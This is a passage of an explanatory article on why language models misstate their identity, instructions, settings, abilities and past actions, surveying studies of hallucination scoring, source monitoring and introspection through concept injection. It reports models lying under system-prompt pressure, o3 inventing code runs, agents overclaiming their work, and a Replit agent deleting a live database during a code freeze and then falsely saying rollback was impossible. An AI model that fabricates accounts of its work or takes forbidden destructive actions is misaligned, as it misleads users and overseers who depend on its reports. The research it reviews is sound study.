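| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 ($t$ = 0.5) | Penalty 3 ($t$ = 0.75) | Penalty 9 ($t$ = 0.9) |
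|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Abstaining scores zero in every column. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75 percent threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most. The company article about their paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, shows how this affects a comparison between two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

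| Result on SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

o4-mini scores slightly higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy alone, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Deducting just 0.05 points for each wrong answer would make gpt-5-thinking-mini score higher.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of the paper, includes an experiment on how accuracy scores discourage a simple remedy. Four leading models each answered every SimpleQA question twice, and the researchers kept an answer only if the model judged its two attempts consistent. This reduced wrong answers in all four models, but it also reduced correct ones, so a developer who cared mainly about accuracy would have a reason not to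 use the method. The researchers propose that test questions state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and abstain when there is one.

Asking a model twice who it is and comparing the answers should catch many of the wrong names that Perceptron Mk1 gives, because they vary so much. It would rarely catch DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which would usually name OpenAI both times.

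Some evidence suggests that changing the reward during training can reduce wrong answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

How much scoring contributes to identity errors is less clear. The ten benchmarks mainly test subjects such as science, mathematics and programming, so they could affect answers about identity only if a general habit of guessing carries over. Developers also know the model's name and have a commercial reason to teach it. Scoring is a more convincing explanation for errors about a model's exact version or settings, because the developer may never have provided an answer and a guess looks more helpful than admitting ignorance.

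### Telling its own words from the user's

A model could also avoid some false claims by working out where its information came from, which is called source monitoring. This is difficult partly because training adjusts the same weights regardless of who wrote the text and keeps no separate record of the source.

Within a conversation, markers in the context do show which messages came from the user and which from the assistant. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested whether six open models from Google and Meta use this information. They adapted a task designed for people. The model sometimes receives a complete word pair to copy, and sometimes receives only the first word and supplies the second itself. It then says whether the second word came from itself or from outside, and rates its confidence from 1 to 6.

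When the question came straight after each pair, the models identified all of their own words correctly. Accuracy on the user's words varied, falling to 47.9 percent for Gemma 3 12B in one condition. The models tended to answer "self", which makes the perfect score less impressive, because a model that always gave that answer would also get all of its own words right.

In the second experiment, the models went through a block of 10 or 20 pairs before any questions about sources. Their accuracy then fell to 47.6 percent for their own words and 66.4 percent for the user's, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

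| Words correctly attributed after the delay | Own words | User's words |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 38.5% | 76.3% |
| With feedback after each answer | 56.7% | 56.5% |
| Both conditions together | 47.6% | 66.4% |

Without feedback, the models attributed 76 percent of the user's words to an outside source, but also 62 percent of their own. Most of them had switched from favouring "self" to favouring "outside" and could barely tell their own words from the user's. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception and told them apart well. Feedback raised average accuracy on the models' own words but lowered it on the user's, and it made Gemma 3 12B give systematically reversed answers.

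The models' confidence also stopped indicating whether their answers were right. In the first experiment, they were more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. After the delay, the average difference was 0.001 points on the six-point scale.

This would matter for a false name given early in a conversation, because if the model later mistakes its own "I'm Claude" for something the user said, the error can look like independent evidence. But the study tested word pairs on fairly small models, and the largest current models may do much better. The researchers also left the context length at their software's default. If a conversation was longer than that, its first words would have dropped out of the context, so the model could not have identified their source.

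### How models mark their own messages

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, looked for the internal signal that such a judgment would need. They placed each of 150 short, neutral texts in a conversation as a message from the assistant, the user, or the system prompt, changing only the message's label and any formatting that goes with it. They compared the resulting activations in 25 open models from 14 developers.

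If a model marks its own messages, the assistant version should stand apart from the other two. The researchers measured this with a ratio of distances between activations:

$$R_A = \frac{D_{US}}{(D_{AU} + D_{AS})/2}$$

The letters $A$, $U$ and $S$ stand for the assistant, user and system versions of the same text. A low ratio means the user and system versions are close to each other and far from the assistant version. Li and colleagues counted a model as having the mark if, in at least one layer after the first third, the assistant version stood out most in at least 80 percent of the texts set aside for testing.

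Thirteen of the 25 models had the mark. The researchers also asked each model who had written the message, and seven models recognised the assistant's messages as their own. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for assistant messages and at most 0.07 for the others. All seven models had the mark, which would happen by chance about 0.4 percent of the time if having the mark and recognising the messages were unrelated.

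Li and colleagues then edited the mark in six of these seven models, testing one both with and without written reasoning. At each layer, they replaced the activations along eight directions with those from the user version of the same text. The models then almost stopped claiming the assistant's messages, and the share of "you" answers fell to 7 percent or less. The reverse edit made models more likely to claim a message from the user, though the size of the effect varied widely. After either edit, the models could still report the last number in the message and multiply two numbers, so the edits had not simply damaged their ability to read or calculate.

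The mark also affected behaviour when nobody asked about authorship. In a number-guessing game, the writer of one message said it would choose the secret number, so the correct move depended on whether the model had written that message. Five of the seven setups passed a preliminary check under at least one version of the instructions. In these, editing the mark changed which role the model played, always in the predicted direction.

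This is strong evidence that some models use an internal mark to identify messages labelled as theirs. But the mark can depend on small formatting details. Chat software adds an empty reasoning section to Qwen3.8-27B's earlier replies, and when the researchers removed it, the probability of "you" without reasoning dropped from 0.79 to 0.10. Qwen3.6-27B has the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B but lacks the mark, so architecture alone doesn't explain it. Li and colleagues suspect that the mark arises when developers train models to work as agents, which have to separate their own actions from the results they receive.

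The mark shows the role a message was given in the conversation, not necessarily who wrote it. Li and colleagues wrote the test texts themselves, but the models identified the texts as their own when the texts carried the assistant label. Post-training data uses the same label. If a developer uses conversations with Claude as training examples for its own model, Claude's replies become assistant messages, and a mark based on that label can't distinguish "I'm Claude" from a sentence about the developer's model.

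## False claims about instructions, settings, abilities and past actions

Developers can teach a model its name in advance, but not its instructions, settings or recent actions, which differ between conversations. Some of this information is in the context, and the model can infer some of the rest, but it has to guess what remains.

| Question about | What the model can read | What it can infer | What it must guess |
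|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The system prompt, if there is one | What kind of product the prompt is for | Why the developer wrote it |
| Knowledge cutoff | A date, if someone has written one in the context | A rough date, from the events it can recall | The exact date |
| Context length | All of the text, but usually no count | A rough length | The exact number of tokens |
| Temperature | Nothing, unless someone has written it in the context | Whether it is very high, from how erratic its own text looks | The value |
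| Abilities | The list of connected tools | Its chances on familiar kinds of task | Whether it will succeed at a new one |
| Past actions | Earlier messages and the results of tools | What probably happened between them | What other systems did, and why |

### Instructions

A model that misstates its system prompt has the correct text in its context, unlike a model that gives a false version number. For example, a shop's assistant might tell a customer that its instructions allow refunds for 30 days when its prompt allows them for 14.

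When a model gives a false answer about its system prompt, it may be mistaken, or it may be hiding the prompt because the developer told it to. Researchers have measured deliberate hiding more than mistakes. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes MASK, a test of honesty with more than 1,500 hand-checked examples. In one of its six categories, the system prompt gives the model some facts privately and encourages it to tell the user something else. Testers usually have to find out what a model believes before they can call its answer a lie, but they can skip that step in this category because the facts are already in the context.

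Even advanced models readily lie under this kind of pressure. But these lies are not confabulations, and they don't show how often a model misreports instructions it has no reason to hide.

A model can also invent instructions when it has none. Researchers could measure this by asking models without a system prompt to describe their instructions and counting how many do. They would have to rule out text added by the hosting company, which the token check can miss. They would also need a rule for scoring answers such as "I was told to be helpful and honest", which may fairly describe the model's post-training but is false as a description of its context.

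A model could also make false claims about its instructions if it mistakes who wrote a message. The small models in Ranjan and colleagues' experiments often confused their own words with the user's after a delay. A model with the same weakness might report a user's earlier request as a developer's instruction, but the experiments did not test system prompts.

### Knowledge cutoff

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training text ends. The developer knows this date, but the model can repeat it only if it appeared in post-training or the system prompt. Otherwise, the model has to estimate it from what it can recall.

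Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested how well models judge the extent of their own knowledge. Their concern was financial forecasting. Analysts often test a model by asking it to "predict" past stock prices, which is meaningless if the model learned those prices in training. The researchers collected 2,226 dated American facts from 1999 to 2026, covering economic statistics, share prices and interest-rate decisions. They asked about each fact in four ways, which made 8,904 prompts per model:

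1. The model chooses the right value from a short list, usually of four.
2. It recalls the value, and its choice also states whether it knows the value or is guessing.
3. It predicts the value, and its choice also states whether it already knows the outcome.
4. It does the same after an instruction to answer as if the date were the end of the previous month.

Figures such as unemployment often barely change from one month to the next, which makes them easy to guess. To measure knowledge, the researchers left out numerical facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's figure. Random guessing would be right about 27 percent of the time on the remaining 1,340 facts.

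GPT-5 answered 76 percent of these 1,340 correctly, and the paper's more detailed results imply that it claimed to know about 45 percent of them. Qian and colleagues conclude that most leading models know more than they say. Comparing the 76 percent with the 38 percent GPT-5 claimed to know overall overstates the gap, because the 38 percent covers all 2,226 facts.

Lucky guesses also raise the number of correct answers. If a model either knows a fact or guesses at random, and $a$ is its accuracy and $c$ the accuracy of guessing, the share it knows is

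$$k = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

For GPT-5 this gives (0.76 − 0.27)/(1 − 0.27), or about 67 percent. The table applies both corrections to the four leading models.

| Model | Correct answers | Estimated share known | Share it claimed to know | Correct when it claimed to know | Correct when it said it didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 67% | 45% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 37% | 36% | 65% | 48% |
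| GPT-4o | 50% | 32% | 29% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 22% | 52% | 58% | 29% |

After these corrections, only GPT-5 clearly understates its knowledge. Llama claims to know more than twice as much as it seems to. DeepSeek claims to know about the right number of facts but is often wrong about which ones, since it was correct on 48 percent of those it said it didn't know. GPT-4o's claims best distinguish the facts it knows from those it doesn't.

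GPT-5 said it didn't know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then picked the correct figure, $55.51, from four options. Such denials may be more reasonable than they look, because someone who recognises a figure in a list may be unable to recall it, and could fairly say they don't know it. For an analyst testing forecasts, though, recognising the price spoils the test as much as recalling it.

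The study also compared the date when each model's knowledge ended with the latest date for which it claimed to know facts. For GPT-5, both fell in the third quarter of 2024, which matches OpenAI's stated cutoff. Llama 3.3 did no better than guessing on facts from after the middle of 2021, but it claimed to know facts from as late as early 2023. Meta gives its cutoff as December 2023. The official cutoff is the date when the training text ended, and a model may have retained little from the last years before it.

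These boundaries depend partly on the researchers' thresholds. Under a different setting, GPT-4o's gap grew from one quarter to six quarters, while Llama's stayed at six or seven.

The fourth kind of prompt told GPT-5 to answer as if it were the previous month. It then claimed prior knowledge 1 percent of the time, down from 39 percent, while its accuracy went from 76 to 75 percent. The instruction invites a kind of role play, so the change isn't necessarily an error. But because accuracy barely changed, the drop shows that the claims weren't based on what the model knew.

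### Context length

An agent working on a long task needs to know how much of its context window it has used, because it may have to shorten its notes before it runs out of room. It has access to all the text it would have to count, but that text normally doesn't include a total.

In *Context Language Models*, Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026) built agents that can edit their own context, and tested whether existing models can estimate how long their context is. They gave three models the same 50 inputs and compared each estimate with the token count the provider reported. On longer inputs, the models tended to repeat certain figures, such as 6,200, 9,800 or 10,400 tokens, for texts of different lengths. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to guess too low, and GPT-5.4 came closest.

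The researchers suspect that the repeated figures come from token counts that the models saw in training. If so, the models produce a plausible count much as they produce a plausible version number. A user could easily mistake an exact figure like 9,800 for a measurement.

The estimates improved when the researchers inserted the correct running count partway through the text, and improved more when the count was closer to the end. For example, a model that misjudges length by 20 percent would be off by 6,400 tokens on a text of 32,000. With a correct count at the halfway point, it would only have to estimate the remaining 16,000 tokens, and the error would fall to 3,200. A count at the three-quarter point would reduce the error to 1,600.

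Developers can address this without waiting for better models, because the serving software already counts tokens and can write the count into the context at each step. In part of their study, Shao and colleagues gave agents this count, and they had the software remind their own system to edit its context shortly before the context reached its limit.

### Temperature

A model can't read its temperature setting, but a high temperature makes its writing stranger, and the model could in principle use that as a clue.

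In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini models to estimate their own sampling temperature. When given only that request, Gemini Pro 1.0 usually replied that it had no temperature, and sometimes it took the question to be about body temperature. After they told it that it was a language model and did have this setting, it correctly estimated that the temperature was fairly low when it was set to 0.5, but at 1.5 it rambled and gave no answer.

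Their last method worked better. They asked the model to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from that sentence whether its own temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals, and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents", and answered "HIGH".

Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal form of introspection. Their definition requires an accurate report and a causal path to it from the internal state, and here the temperature affected the sentence, which affected the answer. They acknowledge that the answers were sometimes wrong but did not try to measure how often.

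Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, tested whether two GPT and two newer Gemini models could tell if their sampling temperature was high or low. They asked each model for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" one, or one with no particular style, at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. All four models nearly always answered "HIGH" after a crazy sentence and "LOW" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. Three of the models also answered "HIGH" more often after writing about unicorns or murlocs, a fictional species from a video game, than after writing about elephants.

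The models were therefore judging how odd the sentence was. This gave the right answers in the elephant example because temperature was the main reason one sentence was odder than the other. When the prompt controlled the style, the models' reports no longer tracked the temperature, so the reports were not reliably grounded in it.

In a second test, each model judged sentences written at clearly low or clearly high temperatures, some its own and some by the other models. The models did no better than chance, and no better on their own settings than on each other's. This comparison is decisive under the stricter definition of introspection that Song and colleagues propose, which requires a model to learn about its internal state more reliably than an outsider could with the same or less computation. They compare the elephant method to showing someone a thermometer reading taken while that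 person slept. The person can correctly report a fever, but so can anyone else who reads the thermometer.

An agent could estimate its temperature better by sending the same question to the model many times and measuring how much the answers vary. A customer could run the same test, so this method wouldn't meet the stricter definition either.

### Abilities

Some claims about abilities are false because they describe things a language model cannot do. After writing a short poem for Comșa and Shanahan, Gemini Pro 1.5 said it had "read the poem aloud several times" while revising it. It could not read aloud, and it had no chance to revise the poem before showing it. Human writers often describe their work this way, so a model asked to describe its creative process is likely to produce a similar sentence.

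*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, in part on questions about the limits of their abilities. In one question, the model must choose which plan for persuading someone it could better carry out, sending thoughtful replies or relying on its charm, wit and beauty. On average, the models scored 62 percent above random guessing on these questions. If every question had two options, as this one does, about 19 percent of the answers would be wrong, a fairly high error rate for questions this easy. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

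It is harder for a model to judge whether it will get a particular question right. If asked directly, the model may repeat what people usually say about such questions. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) avoided this by using two games adapted from research on animals, which can't describe their confidence but can decline a difficult trial.

In the Delegate Game, 17 models answered questions about science and general facts as part of a team:

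1. Each model first answers all the questions alone, which shows which ones it finds hard.
2. It then sees a record of an imaginary teammate's answers to 50 other questions, marked right or wrong.
3. For each question in the game, it either answers or passes the question to the teammate. The aim is for the team to get as many right as possible.

A model with access to its own uncertainty should pass on questions it is likely to get wrong. But it might also pass on questions that just look hard, so Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as topic and length. After that, the correlation between a model's choices and whether it had answered correctly on its own was never above 0.3.

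That is a demanding test, because a model can be confident and wrong. Ackerman therefore also compared the choices with each model's uncertainty, measured by the probabilities it gave to the possible answers when it worked alone. The strongest correlation in this comparison was nearly 0.5. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for about a quarter of the variation in a model's choices, and one of 0.3 for about 9 percent. The "known answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku show that a model can contain a signal of this general kind, though nobody has traced one in this game.

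Most models relied at least as much on how hard a question looked, and they often misjudged which questions were hard for them. Nearly 30 percent of the question features that significantly predicted passing were associated with questions the model was better at. For example, several models passed on questions with numerical answers although they did well on them. Some models rarely passed, even when the teammate had a perfect record. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever raised the team's score above what the better team member would have achieved alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

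The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question from the first round and reads that its earlier answer, which it can't see, was wrong. It has to choose a different one. To do this reliably, it must work out what it would have answered and avoid it. Models sometimes change their answers anyway, so Ackerman repeated the test with a message that the earlier answer had been lost. If $g$ is how often the model changes its answer in the game and $n$ is how often it does so after the neutral message, the score is

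$$\frac{g - n}{1 - n}$$

A model that changes 60 percent of its answers in the game and 20 percent after the neutral message would score 0.5, which is about the best any model achieved. Other strategies, such as picking an unlikely option or answering more randomly, could explain several models' improvements. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had results on both sets of multiple-choice questions that none of these strategies explained.

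Ackerman notes that the two abilities don't go together, since models that did well at one game often did poorly at the other. Newer models generally did better at both. He couldn't entirely rule out that developers had trained some models to recognise the kinds of question those models are bad at.

### Predicting success on longer tasks

The games use questions that a model can answer in one step. An agent that repairs software may take hundreds of steps, and its user will want to know in advance, or at least afterwards, whether the repair works.

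In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success at several points during the work and again when reviewing the finished repair.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate a quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three quarters | Finished repair |
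|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Confidence fell during the work about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the falling estimates don't show growing self-knowledge. The estimates for finished repairs were little better at distinguishing success from failure. Given one successful and one failed repair, the reviewer rated the successful one higher 51 to 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

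The models' estimates were slightly better before any work began, when the reviewer saw only the task and the existing code. The differences were not statistically significant, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its confidence. GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell almost equally for good and bad repairs, so its average estimate became more realistic, but this did not help identify the failures.

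This experiment shows that a user can't get a reliable check by asking the same model to look again. It doesn't test whether an agent can report on its own state while it works, because the reviewer was a separate agent that read the results, as a human programmer could have done.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) also found that every model they tested was overconfident, although most predicted their own successes better than chance. Several leading models became more overconfident as a task went on. The models' decisions about which tasks to accept were roughly rational given their estimated chances of success, so the bad decisions came from estimates that were too high.

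Even a prediction that works may not come from self-knowledge. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) asked a small Qwen model for its confidence at every step of simulated household tasks. In a 64-task trial at temperature zero, the model always stated a confidence of exactly 0.50 at the first step, but across all steps its confidence was higher for a successful attempt than for a failed one in 78 percent of comparisons. Failed attempts usually differ in length from successful ones, so a program that only lowered its confidence with every step could do as well or better without any information about the agent. Researchers therefore have to look at an agent's first few estimates to find out whether it can foresee failure.

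### Past actions

An agent's context often includes a list of the commands it ran and their results, but false reports about what it did are still common. *K-Bench* (2026) gave scientific agents 178 tasks and had three judges compare what each agent did with what it said it had done. The judges found overclaiming in 31.4 percent of their assessments, more than any other fault. The rate was below 10 percent for two systems and above 44 percent for two others. The judges often disagreed about what counted as overclaiming. At least one judge found it in 54.4 percent of runs, but all three found it in only 12.9 percent.

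In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that it had tested an early version of o3 that repeatedly claimed to have run code, although it had no tool for doing so. In one conversation, the model said it had run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the results into its answer. In another, it gave a number that it said it had tested and found to be prime. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, the model blamed a copying error.

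The model could have inferred that it had run no code, since it had no tool for doing so. But when a user asked "How did you get this number?", it could not look up its written reasoning, because the software had removed that reasoning from the context before the new turn. Transluce suggested this missing reasoning as one possible cause of the invented accounts. Another possible cause was training that rewards correct final answers and so encourages guessing.

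Judging by the models' written reasoning, some false reports of this kind are deliberate. Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to carry out a long algorithm exactly as written and give the result. They report that when a request is beyond the model's abilities, its reasoning often shows an intention to pretend it had done the work. Such an answer is a lie rather than a confabulation. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* covers 16 models that ran as agents for dozens to hundreds of hours. The models stated many falsehoods that made their work look better, but the organisers never found a model that had first written down an intention to lie. The two findings are compatible, because the models and tasks differed and an agent can state a falsehood without any reasoning about it.

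In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. The agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. In posts quoted by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the agent told him a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway and it worked, and he called the agent's statement a lie.

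The true answer depended on Replit's backup system, which the agent's weights and record of commands didn't describe. According to Replit's introductory documentation, as reported by The Stack, a rollback also reverses database changes. It's unclear from the news reports whether the agent had this documentation in its context. If it did, the agent misreported something it could read. If it didn't, the agent could have looked the answer up or suggested trying the rollback. Without doing either, it was guessing. The guess would have been plausible, because many database systems can't undo a deletion without a separate backup.

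According to Tom's Hardware, the agent admitted that it had "panicked" and had run database commands without permission. It could check the commands against the conversation and the log, but neither could show that it had panicked, which is the sort of reason a person might give after a serious mistake. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and, according to NDTV, promised to investigate what had happened. He also said that backups existed and that users could restore them with one click. Fortune (2025) reported that the company then separated development databases from live ones and improved its rollback system. Replit's *Data recovery* page now describes separate ways to restore development and live databases, so an agent that had learned the 2025 documentation could still give outdated advice.

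**Grok's suspension.** On 11 August 2025, the social network X briefly suspended the account of Grok, the chatbot made by its sister company xAI. When the account returned, users asked Grok why it had been suspended. Agence France-Presse reported that Grok gave several explanations: a technical fault, X's rules on hateful conduct, and its own statement that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza.

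X's moderation records would show the reason, but Grok apparently had no access to them. It could draw on its earlier posts and on what users were saying about the suspension, and both offered plausible causes. Each answer sounded like first-hand knowledge because the suspended account was Grok's own, but Grok was in no better position than its readers to know why X had suspended it. Elon Musk, who owned both companies, wrote that the suspension was "just a dumb error" and that Grok didn't actually know the reason.

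## Whether a model can detect its own internal states

Grok could not have learned why X suspended its account by examining itself, because the reason was in X's records. But a model computes its own activations, which someone reading the conversation does not see. If the model can use them when it answers a question about itself, it has information that its readers lack.

### Four conditions for introspection

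In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic sets four conditions that a self-report must meet to demonstrate what he calls introspective awareness.

1. *Accuracy.* The report is true.
2. *Grounding.* The state it describes caused it.
3. *Internality.* The state influenced the report inside the model, not through text the model had already written. A model may notice that its earlier replies were strange and conclude that someone has manipulated it. That doesn't count, because any reader could have reached the same conclusion.
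4. *Metacognitive representation.* The model registers that it is in the state before it puts the state into words.

Lindsey explains the fourth condition with a thought experiment. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It may begin with "I am thinking about", as almost any reply would, and then produce "love" because of the stimulation. The reply is true and has an internal cause, but the model did not detect the state before producing the word.

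He tests this condition only indirectly, by asking the model whether it notices anything unusual. Pushing the model towards the word "love" doesn't by itself make "yes" a likely answer, so some further step has to turn that state into a "yes".

### Why looking inward cannot supply a name

Lindsey gives the example of a model that calls itself a transformer only because it has learned to say so. That claim is at least about the model's own structure, whereas a company chooses its model's name, and nothing in the activations determines it.

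Introspection could at most reveal which name a model tends to give. If Kimi K2.5's weights favour "Claude", Kimi with perfect introspection would correctly report that it associates itself with that name, but the name would still be wrong. Better introspection might help a model like Perceptron Mk1 more, which gave more than a dozen names, because it could detect that no name stands out and answer that it doesn't know. The correct name would still have to come from training or the context.

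*Missing the Subject*, by Zakharova, argues more generally, on philosophical grounds, that models can be wrong about whom they are describing. A person can mistake boredom for hunger, but according to the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, someone who feels hungry can't sensibly wonder, "Someone is hungry all right, but is it me?" Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification.

Zakharova argues that language models lack this immunity because they base their self-reports on information that could equally support a judgment about another system. Her example is Comșa and Shanahan's experiment, in which Gemini estimated its temperature from a sentence it had written about elephants. The sentence might show that some model was running at a high temperature, but not which one. She suggests testing whether models judge their own text better than text from other models. Song and colleagues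 made a similar comparison and found no advantage, as her argument would predict.

The argument applies readily to names. A model trained on many conversations with Claude may have learned facts about Claude, such as who made it and when. If the model then states those facts about itself, it is mistaken about which model they describe.

Zakharova also doubts that a model has a lasting self to introspect on. Different data centres may handle successive steps of one conversation, and in her view the chat history that connects them is only an external record. People who define introspection by function can deny that it requires a lasting self. Her point about public information is harder to dismiss, and addressing it requires an experiment in which the text gives no clue to the right answer.

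### Concept injection, step by step

Lindsey's main experiment meets that requirement. It adds to a model's activations in the same way that Ferrando and colleagues did to make Gemma treat a name as known or unknown.

1. Lindsey asks the model to talk about a word, such as "bread", and records its activations just before it replies. He subtracts the average activations for other words, which leaves a pattern specific to bread.
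2. He starts a new conversation and explains that he can inject "thoughts" into the model's network. He then asks whether the model detects one and, if so, what it is about.
3. On some trials he adds the bread pattern, multiplied by a chosen strength, to one layer's activations while the model reads the question and answers it. On control trials he adds nothing. The prompt is identical in both cases.
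4. Another model grades the replies. A reply succeeds only if it is coherent, says that there was an injection, names the right concept, and reports the injection before mentioning the concept.

The order in step 4 matters because an injection also makes the model more likely to talk about the concept, and the model could then notice its own odd wording. Lindsey doesn't count cases like the trial in which Opus 4.1 started to deny any injection, used the word "amphitheaters" mid-denial, remarked that this was odd, and changed its answer.

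Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best of the models tested, succeeding on about 20 percent of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. None of the publicly released Claude models reported an injection in 100 control trials, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3 percent.

The type of failure depended on the strength of the injection. A weak injection often had no visible effect, and a very strong one dominated the reply. After an injection of "vegetables", for example, the model wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Sometimes the model denied the injection but still showed its influence, as when it said it detected nothing and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

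The way Lindsey asked also affected the answers. When he left out the explanation and asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it answered yes in 42 percent of trials with an injection and 20 percent of trials without one. Only 2 of the 50 replies with an injection suggested that it had recognised the concept.

Even the successful replies contained claims that nobody could check. For example, Opus 4.1 described an injected pattern for capital letters as "overly intense". Lindsey's experiment confirms that the model detected the injection and named the concept, but he warns that it may confabulate such descriptions.

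### Accepting a word the model did not choose

In another experiment, Lindsey tested whether models use information about their earlier states without being explicitly asked to introspect. He showed the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind. He then wrote the model's reply himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread", and asked the model whether it had meant to say that. Models usually answered that it was an accident.

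The model could reach this answer by rereading the sentence and seeing that "bread" doesn't fit. It could also use its activations from before the reply, which contain information about what it was going to say. To find out which it did, Lindsey repeated the test but injected the bread pattern while the model was reading the sentence. Opus 4.1 then accepted the word as intentional much more often, and sometimes invented a reason why bread had come to mind.

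Injecting an unrelated word did not have this effect, nor did injecting "bread" after the reply. The visible text was the same throughout, so the model must have used a trace of its earlier activations. This also limits Zakharova's argument, because a model can draw on more than the written record within a conversation.

The most effective layer was just over halfway through the model, earlier than in the main experiment. Lindsey concludes that separate, narrow mechanisms probably produce the two results. He found no evidence of a general ability to inspect any internal state on request.

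### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

A model might say "yes" when asked whether it detects an injection only because the injection makes it more likely to say "yes" to any question. Ferrara (2026) notes in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* that this shift makes simple yes-or-no tests hard to interpret. Lindsey checked for the shift by asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which it normally answers "no", and injections did not make it say "yes" more often.

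Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used stricter checks. They repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model gave a false alarm in its control trials (30 for Qwen, 50 for Llama). They also asked Qwen whether a different model had received an injection. At many layers, an injection into Qwen made it answer yes for the other model roughly as often as for itself.

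That is a practical version of Zakharova's question, "but is it me?" At those layers, a "yes" is not evidence that the model detected anything about itself. At other layers, Qwen said yes clearly more often about itself, and Lederman and Mahowald regard this as evidence of introspection. Some bias remained even there. At one setting, the injected model said 29 percent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16 percent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

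Their main finding concerns what the models said after answering yes.

| At the best layer for each measure | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an injection | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

When the models guessed wrong, they tended to guess common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the injected concept was. If they had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses should often have been near misses, such as "cake" for "bread".

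Three further experiments separated detection from identification:

- The conversation normally includes a short "Ok." from the model before the question. When Lederman and Mahowald replaced it with the injected word, correct identifications by Qwen rose by up to 17.7 percentage points, and detections by at most 11.4.
- When they stopped the injection before the model began its reply, Qwen detected it almost as often as before. It mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection had been in a middle or late layer.
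- Qwen's wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into its replies. Correct ones came later, after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is unusual and then guesses what it was. If the injection continues during the reply, it can make the model more likely to guess the right word. They compare the model's detecting and guessing with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people who notice something about their own thinking and then make up an explanation for it.

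The choice of concept affects whether a model notices the injection, so "content-agnostic" is slightly too strong a term. Opus 4.1 was best at noticing abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". In a study of Gemma 3 27B, the detection rate was 97 percent for "trees" and zero for "monuments". The results show only that a model can notice an injected concept without being able to identify it.

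### Reports that the input can explain

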